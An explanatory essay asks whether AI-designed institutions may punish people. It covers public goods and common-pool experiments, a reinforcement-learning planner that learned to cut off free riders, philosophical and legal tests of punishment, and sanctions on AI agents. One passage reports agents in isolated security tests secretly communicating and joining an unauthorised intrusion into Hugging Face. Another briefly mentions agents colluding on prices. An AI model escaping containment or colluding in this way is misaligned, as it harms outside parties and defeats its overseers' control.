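# Should institutions designed by AI be allowed to punish, and how can the sanctions they learn be audited?

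## Background: cooperation problems, institutions and rules found by training

An institution is a standing set of rules, with a way of applying them, that governs how members of a group may act and what happens if they do not comply. Tax systems are institutions, and so are a public library's rules on due dates and late fees. Most institutions rely to some extent on sanctions, which are costs that someone imposes, or benefits that someone withholds, because of what a person did. Until recently, such rules came from legislators, managers or custom. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also trained AI systems to search for rules that make groups cooperate, and some of those systems have learned rules that cut off people who contribute little or nothing. The question of whether anyone may impose such rules on people or on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) concerns cooperation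 and authority as much as software.

### The public goods game

Much of the research on cooperation uses the public goods game, an experiment in which each member of a group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among the members, regardless of how much each put in. A free rider is a member who contributes little or nothing but benefits from the others' contributions.

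*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) uses a game in which four players have 20 coins each and the experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6. Each coin put in the pool becomes 1.6 coins, so each player gets 0.4 of a coin back. Giving a coin therefore leaves the giver 0.6 worse off and the group as a whole 0.6 better off. A player who gives *g* coins when the whole group gives *G* ends the round with 20 − *g* + 0.4*G*.

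| What the players do | Pool after multiplying | Each giver ends with | Each free rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four give 20 | 128 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three give 20, one gives 0 | 96 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Two give 20, two give 0 | 64 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| One gives 20, three give 0 | 32 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Nobody gives | 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A player who switches from giving everything to giving nothing gains 12 coins, whatever the other three do. If the others all give everything, the player finishes with 44 coins instead of 32; if they all give nothing, the player finishes with 20 instead of 8. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. But when the first player switches, the other three lose 8 coins each, or 24 in total, and if all four switch, they each finish with 20 coins instead of 32.

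The trap depends on the return per coin, which is the multiplier divided by the size of the group. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) state in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* that when the return is below 1, a player does best by giving nothing, even though the group does best when everyone gives everything. If the return were above 1, each player would gain by giving, and the group would need no institution. Many ordinary situations involve the same conflict between individual and group interests. Fehr and Gächter give the example of a queue, which serves everyone as long as people keep their places, although each person would like to jump it.

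Real players' contributions start well above zero and then fall. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve such experiments in which average contributions began at 40 to 60 percent of the players' money, but by the final round 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. In their own sessions, with 112 students, between 53 and 75 percent gave nothing in the last round when they had no way to punish each other. They attribute the decline to many people cooperating conditionally, which means they give while others give but stop when others don't, because they dislike being taken advantage of.

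That slide is common but not universal, and how far people give in to the temptation to keep their coins varies a lot. Alsobay and colleagues ran the game under 360 conditions with 7,100 participants, and players who could not punish still gave about 73 percent of their coins on average. Some of those groups could chat, and in some the coins started out in the pool, so the setting may explain much of the difference. Letting players punish one another raised contributions further, but it left some groups much richer and others much poorer.

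### Common pools

In a common-pool problem, what people take now also affects how much is available later. When several boats share a fishing ground, a fish that one boat takes is gone for the rest, and the fish left in the water determine next year's stock.

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, built a laboratory version of this problem. The one difference from the fishing case is that a manager hands out the resource. Four players receive units from a pool of 200, and each keeps some and sends the rest back. The returned units grow by 40 percent, but the pool cannot rise above 200, and once it is empty it stays empty. If the manager hands out everything, the pool lasts indefinitely when each player keeps about 29 percent, but shrinks by 30 percent a round when each keeps half. Any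 single player can do better for a while by keeping more than the others.

A player who receives nothing has nothing to send back, so cutting someone off as a sanction also removes their means of making amends. In the public goods game, a sanctioned player can still make amends because everybody gets another 20 coins each round.

### What an institution adds

In the worked round, a player gains 12 coins by free riding. Announcing a rule that everyone must give 20 doesn't change that. The rule changes the incentive only if someone can see who gave what and breaking it has consequences. A fine of more than 12 coins makes full giving the better choice for a player who is certain of being caught. For a player who expects to be caught half the time, the fine would have to be more than 24, so weaker monitoring requires larger fines.

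The institution could instead leave the player's own coins alone and withhold the payout. Say three players give 20 coins each and the fourth gives nothing. If the 96 coins in the pool go only to the three givers, each of them ends with 32, the same as under full cooperation, and the free rider ends with 20 rather than 44. The free rider is 24 coins worse off, even though the institution took none of the coins that player already held.

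Lasting institutions tend to have more than rules and penalties. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a table that draws on Elinor Ostrom's 1990 work on fisheries, irrigation systems and similar shared resources, lists eight features. They include clear boundaries, a fair match between what users put in and take out, monitors who answer to the users, sanctions that vary with the seriousness and context of the offence, quick and cheap ways to settle disputes, and a say for most of those affected in changing the rules. Finding these features in enduring institutions doesn't establish that each was necessary. Still, about half of the eight concern limits on whoever holds power over the users, and the coin arithmetic includes none of those limits.

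### How training finds a rule

Writing a good rule by hand is hard when a game runs for many rounds and people react to the rule in ways no simple theory predicts. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review attempts to have a planner find such rules. A planner is an AI system that sets allocations or sanctions for a group. The common-pool study by Koster and colleagues is a good example because its steps are typical.

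The researchers first choose an objective, the quantity that training maximizes. Theirs was the total number of units that the four players kept for themselves over 40 rounds. It included no term for fairness, free riding or punishment. Other teams have chosen different objectives. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a planner for tax policy whose objective was total income multiplied by a measure of equality. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used the votes of players who had tried two ways of sharing out the pool and picked the one they preferred.

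A planner learns from far more games than anyone could pay people to play; training the one in the common-pool study took 500,000 rounds of adjustment. So the researchers recorded 537 games among real participants, mostly under simple hand-written rules, and trained simulated players to imitate the participants. Each simulated player is a neural network, a chain of arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. It takes in nine figures (the four current offers, what each of the four players sent back last time, and the size of the pool) and predicts how much a person in that seat would send back. Training changes the adjustable numbers until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

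The planner, another neural network, is then trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. It takes in the previous round's four offers, the four amounts returned, and the size of the pool, and it outputs five shares, one for each player and one to hold in reserve. Its early choices are more or less arbitrary. After each batch of simulated games, a program computes the objective and adjusts the network's internal numbers in the direction that would have raised it. Over many repetitions, this produces a learned policy, which is a mapping from situations to decisions that no person wrote.

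Finally, the researchers stop training the planner and test it on new people playing for real money. In the first such test, 40 groups of four played under the planner. It raised total earnings well above those under the hand-written rules, partly by cutting off players for a few rounds when they sent nothing back.

The simulated player is probably the least reliable part of this procedure. Imitation works best in situations like those on record, and Tacchetti and colleagues warn that it can fail badly outside them. They also note a circular problem, since designing a good rule requires a good model of how people respond to it, and people can only show how they respond once the rule exists. If no participant in the recorded games ever went three rounds without an offer and then received a generous one, the simulated players' reaction to that treatment is an extrapolation, and the planner's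 sanction is based on it. The tax planner shows how extreme the results can be when the players are artificial agents that pursue their own rewards and are not modelled on human data. It proposed marginal rates above 50 percent at every income level and as high as 80 percent on lower incomes.

Researchers can reduce the problem by alternating between human games and retraining, and in the common-pool study the simulated players closely predicted the new participants' behaviour. But those participants all came from the United Kingdom and the United States, and only a bonus payment was at stake. A rule that works well with new participants may also still fail against people who set out to exploit it. Participants who know that their play will shape the rule might even change how they play to make it favour them.

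### Why there is no text to read

The learned policy is a file of numbers and a recipe for combining them with the nine inputs. No number or group of numbers has to correspond to a rule such as "a player who returns nothing loses the next two offers", so the policy can't be read like a library's notice of late fees. The common-pool planner also keeps a memory of the game so far, so two players who behaved identically in the last round can receive different offers because of earlier rounds.

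Koster and colleagues could work out a good deal about the network by watching it. It gives the same output whenever it gets the same inputs and history, so researchers can feed it invented cases and record its answers. Even after such probing, they wrote that its policy "remains hard to understand or explain". The vote-seeking planner of 2022 was easier to understand because it was designed without memory, which let researchers plot its whole policy as a surface on a chart. The chart showed that players who gave less than about half their money got almost nothing back.

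### Who designs, who applies, who bears

People who argue about "AI punishment" often have different cases in mind. A machine can design a rule, apply it, or bear the sanction, and it can do any one of these without the others.

| Designs the rule | Applies it | Bears the sanction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | A person | A town council sets parking fines and a warden writes the ticket |
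| People | A machine | A person | A legislature sets a speed limit; a camera and its software issue the fine |
| An AI system | People | A person | A library has a trained system work out which late fees bring the most books back, and librarians charge them |
| An AI system | A machine | A person | A delivery platform trains a system to keep orders moving, and the system stops offering jobs to couriers who decline too many |
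| People | A machine | An AI agent | A shop's website blocks an automated buyer that sends too many requests |
| An AI system | A machine | An AI agent | A trained planner gives less computing time to agents that draw on a shared store of data and add nothing to it |

Mistakes can arise at different points in these cases. A speed camera that misreads a number plate has misapplied a good rule. The library's fees might be unreasonable from the start, but a librarian can waive one for a reader who was in hospital. The courier may find nobody who can make such an exception. When the target is an AI agent, the harm can fall on someone else, as blocking the automated buyer mostly inconveniences whoever was waiting for the goods. In the experiments of Koster and colleagues, an AI system both designed and applied the rule, and people bore the sanction.

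The cases with AI agents are no longer only hypothetical. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that institutional design must become a distinct focus of AI research, and proposes experiments in which matched populations of agents work under different rules. The paper opens with an incident from July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI's internal security tests found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Törnberg builds on papers from earlier in the year that treat the control of AI agents as an institutional problem. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, reports the first results of another research programme of this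 kind and uses the term "algorithmic institution" for a system that gives agents the rules that apply, tracks who may do what, and determines what happens after it intervenes.

Free riding works differently among AI agents because an operator can copy an agent, replace it or run it under a new name. A bad reputation may therefore not follow the agent, and a sanction may fall on one its owner has already discarded. Törnberg concludes that identifiable people or organisations must be held accountable, backed by records of what each agent did and which model it ran on.

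That helps with the question of whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't justify the sanction. The justification for a learned rule is hard to find because nobody decided that a player who sends nothing back should receive nothing for a few rounds. The researchers decided that players should earn as much as possible in total, and defending that aim doesn't automatically defend every rule that serves it. Old customs often have no author either, but the people who live under them can usually say what they are and argue about them. Before a learned rule is used outside the laboratory, we need to settle who owes the sanctioned person a justification when no one chose the sanction, and how anyone can check a rule that exists only as numbers. Tacchetti and colleagues report that researchers in the field do not consider mechanisms designed by AI ready for use in the real world.

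## What counts as punishment when no one intended to punish

The planner that Koster and colleagues trained cut people off. People who lose money this way may well feel punished, even though nobody chose the rule. Whether the loss counts as punishment matters in practice, because many legal systems have safeguards against wrongful punishment, such as a high standard of proof, that don't apply to a price rise.

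### The standard definition

Philosophers usually start from a definition that Antony Flew, Stanley Benn and H.L.A. Hart developed between 1954 and 1960. Thomsen (2022), in *What is punishment?*, quotes the version in Hart's essay "Prolegomenon to the Principles of Punishment". In Hart's standard case, punishment has five features:

- It involves pain or something else that people normally find unpleasant.
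- It responds to an offence against legal rules.
- It falls on an actual or supposed offender, for that offence.
- Human beings other than the offender administer it intentionally.
- The authority that imposes it comes from the legal system whose rules the offender broke.

Hart defined punishment with courts in mind. In *Non-Paradigmatic Punishments*, Brown Coverdale and Wringe read the terms of his definition more broadly, so that a school can punish a pupil and a company can be punished.

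In 1965 Joel Feinberg argued that such definitions leave out condemnation. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* explains, he thought condemnation separated punishment from "nonpunitive penalties" such as parking tickets, demotions and failing grades. A driver who gets a parking ticket loses money, but hardly anyone thinks of the driver as a wrongdoer. According to the lecture notes in Pomona College's *The Expressive Theory*, Feinberg also used the idea to expose attempts to punish people while avoiding the legal constraints on punishment.

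Thomsen doubts that every one of these conditions is necessary. A child who refuses to speak to a parent for a week is arguably punishing the parent, despite having no authority to do so. Thomsen finds it strange to require that the punisher be human, since a sufficiently human-like alien could presumably punish too. He tests whether punishment must express condemnation by imagining a hostile AI that rules the world in 2092 and gives people electric shocks in proportion to their breaches of its rules. Everyone knows it has no moral views, so the shocks express no disapproval, yet it seems natural to say that it punishes. But Thomsen stipulates that this AI is sentient and can form intentions. His case is therefore a reason to drop condemnation from the definition, but it doesn't show that a planner that only turns nine numbers into five can punish.

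### Prices, taxes and withheld benefits

Several other measures also leave people worse off.

| Measure | Example | How it differs from punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A driver pays for two hours' parking | The driver has broken no rule and may buy as many hours as they like |
| Tax | A worker pays income tax | The government wants the money, and the burden is a side effect |
| Compensation | A reader pays for a lost library book | The sum depends on the loss and not on how badly the reader behaved |
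| Precaution | A health authority isolates someone with an infectious disease | The isolation depends on a future risk and ends when the risk does |
| Benefit not given | A foundation turns down a grant application | The applicant did nothing wrong and keeps what they had |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of tax suggests a useful way to identify a punishment, which is to ask whether the measure has to burden someone to achieve its purpose. It would be better if a government could raise the same revenue without burdening anyone, but a punishment that burdened no one would have failed.

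Withheld benefits are harder to classify, and they matter here because the common-pool planner withheld them. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, start from a classic definition in biology, in which one individual cheats, the individual it harmed hurts the cheat at some loss to itself, and the cheat then cooperates more. Some researchers also count withholding help from a cheat. Raihani and Bshary leave it out because the withholder loses nothing, so the behavior poses little evolutionary puzzle. That makes sense in biology, but a player who is denied income is no better off if the manager also loses something by withholding it. For institutions, it makes more sense to ask what the person would have received if they had acted differently. A manager who makes offers to everyone except the player who sent nothing back is withholding a benefit because of what that player did, while a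 foundation that funds one project because it preferred it to another is not.

A charge that everyone calls a fine can work as a price. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with the children when parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only recorded late pickups. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. The six centres withdrew the fine at the start of week 17.

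| Average late pickups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and could not rule out either. Parents may have learned about the consequences of being late, because their contract had not specified what would happen if they were often late, and the fine gave them reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they would face. Or the fine may have changed what lateness meant, so that parents stopped seeing the wait with their child as a kindness they shouldn't exploit and began seeing it as a service they could buy.

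Ten centres in one part of one city can't show that fines usually backfire. The fine was also small, at a time when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and the fine for illegal parking was 75. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. But the study shows that the people who design a sanction don't control how others understand it. This is especially a problem for learned rules, which come with no message. A player whose offer drops to zero could take it as a reprimand, a software fault or the going rate for keeping one's units.

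### When a learned rule cuts someone off

When the planner offers nothing to a player who sent nothing back, the loss is unpleasant and follows from what the player did. The experimenters also have some authority, since the players agreed to take part in their game. Hart's other conditions fit poorly. Nobody announced a rule for the player to break, the network has no evident belief that anyone is an offender, and the researchers who trained it intended only for the group to earn more.

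The planner could be seen as taking a precaution. Thomsen describes a case in which partygoers break into an abandoned laboratory, catch a dangerous infection and spend their quarantine in a disused prison. They did something reckless and the authorities lock them up for it, but many people would hesitate to call this punishment, because the government only wants to stop the infection and the hardship serves no purpose. Similarly, units that go to a player who keeps everything never return to the pool, so withholding them protects the pool however the player feels about it. But cutting players off may also raise earnings through deterrence, by making them afraid of being cut off again. The objective rewards both effects equally, so we can't tell from it which one the planner relies on.

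A simpler rule causes more trouble for the definition. Suppose a manager divides the common pool among four players in proportion to what each sent back in the previous round. Three players send back 20 units each and the fourth sends back nothing. In the next round, the three each get a third of the pool and the fourth gets nothing. The fourth player then has nothing to send back, so they get nothing in every later round. Someone could write this rule in one line, think it fair, and never notice that sending back nothing once excludes a player for the rest of the game. Nobody intended or foresaw the exclusion, yet it is a heavier sanction than losing a few rounds.

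### Intention or effect

On an intention-based test, a measure is punishment only if someone imposes the burden as a goal or as a means to a goal, which is why taxes and quarantine do not count. Applied to a learned rule, the test gives unstable answers. While nobody has examined the planner's behaviour, nobody intends the exclusions. Then an analyst charts the policy and finds that it cuts people off and that contributions hold up because of this. If the managers keep the planner for that reason, they are now using the burden as a means, and the rule becomes punishment even though it treats everyone as it did before. An organisation could therefore avoid the safeguards on punishment by not examining what its planner does.

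It is hard to define punishment by intention even when the punisher is human. Thomsen imagines two offenders who serve identical three-year sentences for equally serious crimes. One judge intended all the hardships of prison, while the other knew of and intended only the loss of liberty. It would be odd to say that the first offender received a much harsher punishment. Brown Coverdale and Wringe draw a similar lesson from probation and electronic monitoring, and argue that the test is whether people experience the treatment as burdensome. But burden can't be the whole test either, because income tax is burdensome and isn't punishment.

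The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with a related problem, that a government could avoid the duty to hold a fair trial by reclassifying a crime as a "regulatory" or "disciplinary" matter. The Court's *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) describes the three criteria it applies, which come from the 1976 case *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands*: how national law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence, and the severity of the penalty the person risks, measured by the maximum the law allows. If national law classifies the offence as criminal, that settles it, but any other label is only a starting point. To judge the nature of the offence, the Court considers, among other things, whether the rule binds everyone or only a specific group, whether it has a punitive or deterrent purpose, and whether the penalty depends on a finding of guilt.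 Either the nature of the offence or the severity of the penalty can be enough for the Court to treat the matter as criminal.

Under the Engel criteria, traffic fines and penalty points can count as criminal. A tax surcharge of only 10 percent also counted, because its purpose was to punish and deter. Ordinary tax proceedings and police supervision to prevent crime don't count. The criteria therefore consider the purpose of a rule as well as its effects, but they don't require anyone to find out what a particular official was thinking.

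A test like this suits learned rules better than a search for intentions. A rule would count as punitive if it imposes a burden because of what someone did and works by making that conduct unattractive. It would also count if the burden that follows from the conduct is severe, whatever the explanation. The proportional rule meets this second condition because its exclusion is permanent.

Researchers can investigate how a learned rule works by running the policy again under changed conditions, which they can't do with a judge. They could replace the simulated players with ones that never react to being cut off. If cutting players off still raises earnings, the exclusions are at least partly a precaution that protects the pool. If the gain disappears, the exclusions were working through deterrence, as many punishments do. The answer would be only as reliable as the simulated players.

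One objection is that this test covers every incentive. Shops keep the deposit on bottles that customers don't return, and insurers charge more after an accident. These costs depend on conduct and discourage it. What happens after someone pays partly distinguishes a price from a sanction. Someone who pays a price has permission to act and can do the same thing tomorrow on the same terms, whereas a sanction for a breach often grows with repetition or affects the person's later dealings, as when a player resumes giving and still gets less than the others. This distinction doesn't settle every case, and library late fees may always be borderline.

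A broad test of punishment can avoid the serious objection that every punitive rule would need a full trial. The European Court of Human Rights does not always apply the full guarantees of a criminal trial to tax surcharges and minor traffic offences. A late fee might need only a clear notice and someone to complain to. Thomsen also points out that calling something punishment doesn't make it wrong, so a broad test would still allow incentives, but whoever uses them would have to give a justification in proportion to what is at stake.

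The Court's method is more useful here than its decisions, which concern proceedings by states and do not always treat heavy losses as criminal penalties. In one case the Court held that disciplinary proceedings that could end with a lawyer struck off the register were not criminal, partly because the rules applied only to a professional group with a special status. A delivery platform could make the same argument about its couriers. Severity should therefore count for more when judging learned rules than it did in that case, because losing access to work can cost a courier far more than a traffic fine.

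"Punishment" can still mean a sanction that an authority imposes for breaking a rule and that expresses disapproval. Few learned rules fit that description when training ends, but a rule may come to fit it later, when an organisation puts it in force, tells people what it requires and blames those who don't comply. The organisation then supplies the authority and the disapproval that the network lacked. But safeguards are needed earlier, as soon as the rule has a punitive effect.

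### Sanctions on AI agents

The options are different when an AI agent is the target. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes three kinds of sanction for agents that collude, for example by keeping prices high together. Operators can lower an agent's reward or trust score. They can restrict what it can do by closing its communication channels, blocking its access to shared memory or taking away its tools. Or they can limit its participation by confining it to low-value dealings, banning it temporarily or excluding it permanently. Idowu and colleagues suggest that operators could increase any of these sanctions after repeated violations.

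Of these, a negative reward during training is the furthest from punishment in the ordinary sense. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues that Idowu and colleagues describe, competing platforms learned to keep prices high until the researchers added a penalty for charging more than the market average. As the penalty increased, collusion fell almost to zero. Psychologists would recognise this as conditioning. But the penalty is a term in the formula that updates the agent, so it changes the agent directly, whereas a fine gives offenders a reason to behave differently without changing them.

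Removing an agent's tools or network access can be a precaution or a sanction, depending on the terms. Disconnecting a hijacked agent until it is repaired is closer to quarantine. Banning an agent for 1,000 transactions because of a past breach, even if the fault is fixed on the first day, is a sanction.

Whatever the sanction, there may be no one who can understand it as condemnation. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, cite the argument that an AI system can't be held responsible because it is not sensitive to moral reasoning. They also review studies by Lima and colleagues in which participants wanted to punish AI systems that had caused harm, even though they doubted that the punishment would work as retribution or deterrence. Most participants were unwilling to grant those systems assets or independence, and a system without assets can't pay a fine. Ungless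 and colleagues suspect that the public may not see even deletion, which resembles a death penalty, as harming the system. A sanction can still change the behaviour of an agent that doesn't understand blame. For example, an agent that plans ahead may avoid a breach because losing its network access would stop it from finishing a task.

A sanction on an AI agent often falls on someone else. If an exchange fines a trading bot, the firm that runs it pays. The exchange may want this, since the firm can understand the complaint and correct the bot. But Idowu and colleagues warn that such sanctions can be unfair to organisations whose agents developed behaviour that nobody programmed, especially when several agents produced the outcome together and investigators can't tell which one was responsible.

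Courts already face a version of this problem with companies. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) describes a case about illegal building in Italy, where the authorities confiscated land from companies that had not been parties to the criminal proceedings. The Court held that this was incompatible with the Convention because no one had established the companies' own liability. An automatic fine on a bot can likewise penalize the firm behind it without anyone establishing that the firm was liable. Ungless and colleagues mention a proposal by the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch to designate a person in advance who would be liable for an AI system's crimes. The sanction would then fall on someone who can understand blame and answer it, but if that person had no real control over the system, they would be punished for something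 they could not have prevented.

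## Punitive rules that learning systems have found

The common-pool planner learned to cut players off although nobody asked it to punish anyone. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) compared it with three hand-written rules. They then studied its behaviour and wrote a one-line rule that worked almost as well and that players liked better.

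### The game and three hand-written rules

The manager who divides the common pool is either a fixed formula or the planner. Each player sees all four offers and uses a slider to choose how much of their own offer to send back. If *R* is the size of the pool, *e* an offer and *c* the amount a player sends back, the next round starts with a pool of

min(200, *R* − sum of all *e* + 1.4 × sum of all *c*)

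The pool can lose more than two thirds of its value in one round. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes a sample round in which the manager offers 50 units to each of four players and they send back 28, 14, 0 and 0. Those 42 units grow to only 58.8.

For comparison with the planner, the researchers wrote three rules by hand. All three start with equal offers. After that they use the formula

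offer = *w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *c*/*C*

where *c* is what the player sent back in the previous round and *C* is what the whole group sent back. The weight *w* sets the balance between an equal share and a share in proportion to what each player returned. For the pool of 58.8 units in the sample round, the next offers would be:

| Rule | *w* | Player who sent back 28 | Player who sent back 14 | Each player who sent back 0 |
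|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 27.0 | 17.2 | 7.4 |
| Proportional | 0 | 39.2 | 19.6 | 0 |

The equal rule makes free riding most attractive, because the two players who kept all 50 units are already ahead and get the same new offer as everyone else. The proportional rule removes that advantage but leaves those two players with nothing to send back.

### The poverty trap

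Koster and colleagues call permanent exclusion under the proportional rule a poverty trap, and players can also slide into it gradually. Suppose three players send back 70 percent of every offer and the fourth sends back 35 percent. The fourth player's share of the pool falls from 25 percent to 14, then to 8, then to 4. If the player then matches the others' 70 percent, their share stays at 4 percent, because the rule compares amounts and a player with a small offer can only send back a small amount. To recover, they would have to send back a larger fraction than the others for several rounds. If the player instead keeps sending back 35 percent, the offer soon drops below one unit, and they can no longer send back anything because the game only let players send back whole units.

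By that stage, the sanction depends little on the player's current behaviour. A player who has reformed completely still gets 4 percent. Koster and colleagues compare the trap to cuts in unemployment benefits, which can make it harder for people to find work.

### Earnings, inequality and survival of the pool

Experiment 1 had 640 participants in 160 groups of four. Forty groups played under each of the three formulas and 40 under the planner. The players didn't know that the game would last 40 rounds, and their bonus depended on what they had kept by a randomly chosen round, which discouraged them from planning around the end. They had to work out the manager's rule from its offers.

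The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. In a group of four, it is 0 if everyone earns the same and 0.75 if one player earns everything.

| Rule | Total earnings | Gini coefficient | Games in which the pool lasted all 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Lowest | About 0.1 | 5%, with all four players active |
| Mixed | Higher than under the equal rule | About 0.1 | 30%, with all four players active |
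| Proportional | Highest of the three formulas | Just under 0.4 | 60%, but never with all four players active |
| Planner | About 150% above the proportional rule | Just over 0.2 | 65%, with all four players active in 55% of these |

Under the equal and mixed rules, the pool usually collapsed and everyone earned little, so the low Gini coefficients are not a sign of success. Under the proportional rule, the pool often survived because most of the players were gone. In some games only one player was left, with the whole pool and no reason to overuse it.

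The planner did much better, though not on every measure. It kept the pool going longer than the equal and mixed rules did, but did not differ clearly from the proportional rule. It kept more players active than the equal and proportional rules did, but not more than the mixed rule. About a third of its games still ended with an empty pool.

Under the proportional rule, groups that earned more were also more unequal. The pattern was reversed in the planner's games that lasted to the end, where higher-earning groups were more equal (a correlation of −0.5 between earnings and the Gini coefficient), even though equality was not part of the objective.

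### What the planner learned to do

The planner cut players off often, but usually for only one to five rounds. When it let a player back in, it tended to make a generous offer, which gave the player something substantial to send back. Koster and colleagues compare this to "generous tit-for-tat", a strategy for repeated two-person games in which a player usually answers betrayal with betrayal but sometimes forgives it.

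They suggest that the large offers served to coax players into cooperating again. Their evidence is that the planner's offers were most closely related to what players sent back in the same round, while offers under the proportional rule followed what players had sent back in the previous round. This is suggestive, but players who receive larger offers can send back more, so part of the same-round relationship would appear whatever the planner did.

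The planner was also harsher when the pool was low. To test this, Koster and colleagues gave it false readings of the pool in games with simulated players. It divided the pool about as unequally as the proportional rule does when it received a tenth of the true figure, and more equally when it received an inflated one.

The arithmetic of the game probably explains much of this. The pool can't exceed 200 units, so if players send back more than about 143 in a round, the extra growth is lost. When the pool is nearly full, the group loses little if the planner makes an offer to someone who may keep it all. When the pool is low, every unit sent back becomes 1.4 units, while a unit given to a free rider produces nothing. The planner has no other reason to treat free riders badly, because a unit counts the same toward its objective whether a free rider or a cooperator keeps it.

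A rule that makes sense for the pool may be hard to defend to the person who loses the offer. A benefits office that followed the same pattern would be strictest in a recession, when its claimants had the fewest alternatives.

The planner also did not make its groups as equal as it could have. In later simulations, the researchers added a penalty for inequality to the objective. As they increased its weight, the players' earnings became more equal but the total fell. Anyone who uses such a planner therefore has to decide how much of the total to give up for equality, even if they decide by leaving equality out of the objective.

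A supplementary chart in the 2024 version shows that the planner also cut off players who had just sent back a sizable amount, which fits badly with the idea that it penalized only defectors. The readable rule that the researchers wrote later did not do this. The planner has a memory, so it may have been reacting to earlier rounds, or it may have been directing scarce units to players who were likely to return even more. Either way, the players it cut off got nothing and could not find out why. It is hard to say whether this was a wrongful sanction, because nobody could state the rule and so check whether the players had broken it.

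### A rule that fits on one line

After studying the planner, the researchers tried to capture its main features in a rule that they could explain to players. They kept the formula for mixing equal and proportional shares but let the weight depend on the size of the pool:

*w* = (*R*/200)<sup>*k*</sup>

The researchers tried about a hundred values of *k* on simulated players and chose 22, which produced the highest earnings. With a power this high, the rule is close to proportional unless the pool is almost full.

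| Size of the pool | Weight on equal shares (*w*) |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1 |
| 190 | 0.32 |
| 180 | 0.10 |
| 160 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.0000002 |

When the pool is only a tenth below its maximum, what players sent back gets 90 percent of the weight. With the power of 22, a player who sent back nothing gets a substantial offer again only when the others have nearly refilled the pool. Lower powers would have let players back in sooner, but with offers so small that they could hardly take part.

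The researchers chose the rule's exponent because it raised earnings in simulation. The rule is not a copy of the planner, because they did not require it to make the same decisions. The division of labour also differed, because people wrote the formula, used simulations to choose one number in it, and had software apply it.

Experiment 2 compared the proportional rule, the readable rule and the planner, with 40 groups under each. The readable rule and the planner produced higher earnings than the proportional rule and kept more players active. The researchers found no difference in earnings between the readable rule and the planner, but earnings were more equal under the readable rule than under either alternative.

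For Experiment 3, the researchers trained new simulated players on 990 games, including games under the first planner and the readable rule, and then trained a new planner on these players. With 80 groups under each rule, total earnings were slightly higher under the new planner than under the readable rule, but the difference was only moderately significant (p < 0.05). Earnings were again more equal under the readable rule, and this difference was much clearer.

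After playing under a manager, participants in both experiments said how far they agreed with eight statements about it, including that its policy was fair, that it was easy to understand and that they would like to play with it again. They rated the readable rule higher on all of these points and also thought it did more to encourage cooperation.

The players' higher ratings for the readable rule may reflect the rule itself, its more equal results or simply the better explanation they got of it, so the ratings are not enough to show that people prefer rules they can understand, even at some cost. Players under the readable rule read that the manager would give to everyone when there was plenty in the pool, and would favour those who had sent back the most when there was little. Those under the planner read only that it aimed to help all players make as much money as possible, a message that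 Koster and colleagues kept vague on purpose. A test in which some players got the readable rule with only the vague message would help to separate these possibilities. The comparison is still informative about practice, because the researchers had no short and accurate explanation of the planner to give.

Forty rounds might also be too few for people to learn how a manager works. In Experiment 4, 80 new groups played three games in a row under either the second planner or the proportional rule. The planner's groups earned more in every game, even though only the players under the proportional rule were told the sustainable rate of 29 percent. Experience seems to have helped the planner's groups, since their earnings rose from the first game to the third, while earnings under the proportional rule fell. The experiment did not include the readable rule, so it can't show whether players would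 have done equally well under that rule over several games.

### When the objective was votes

The planner in the 2022 "Democratic AI" study by Koster and colleagues was trained to win votes, and it also learned to sanction free riders. Punishment is therefore not limited to planners that maximize earnings, which might punish only because doing so raises earnings.

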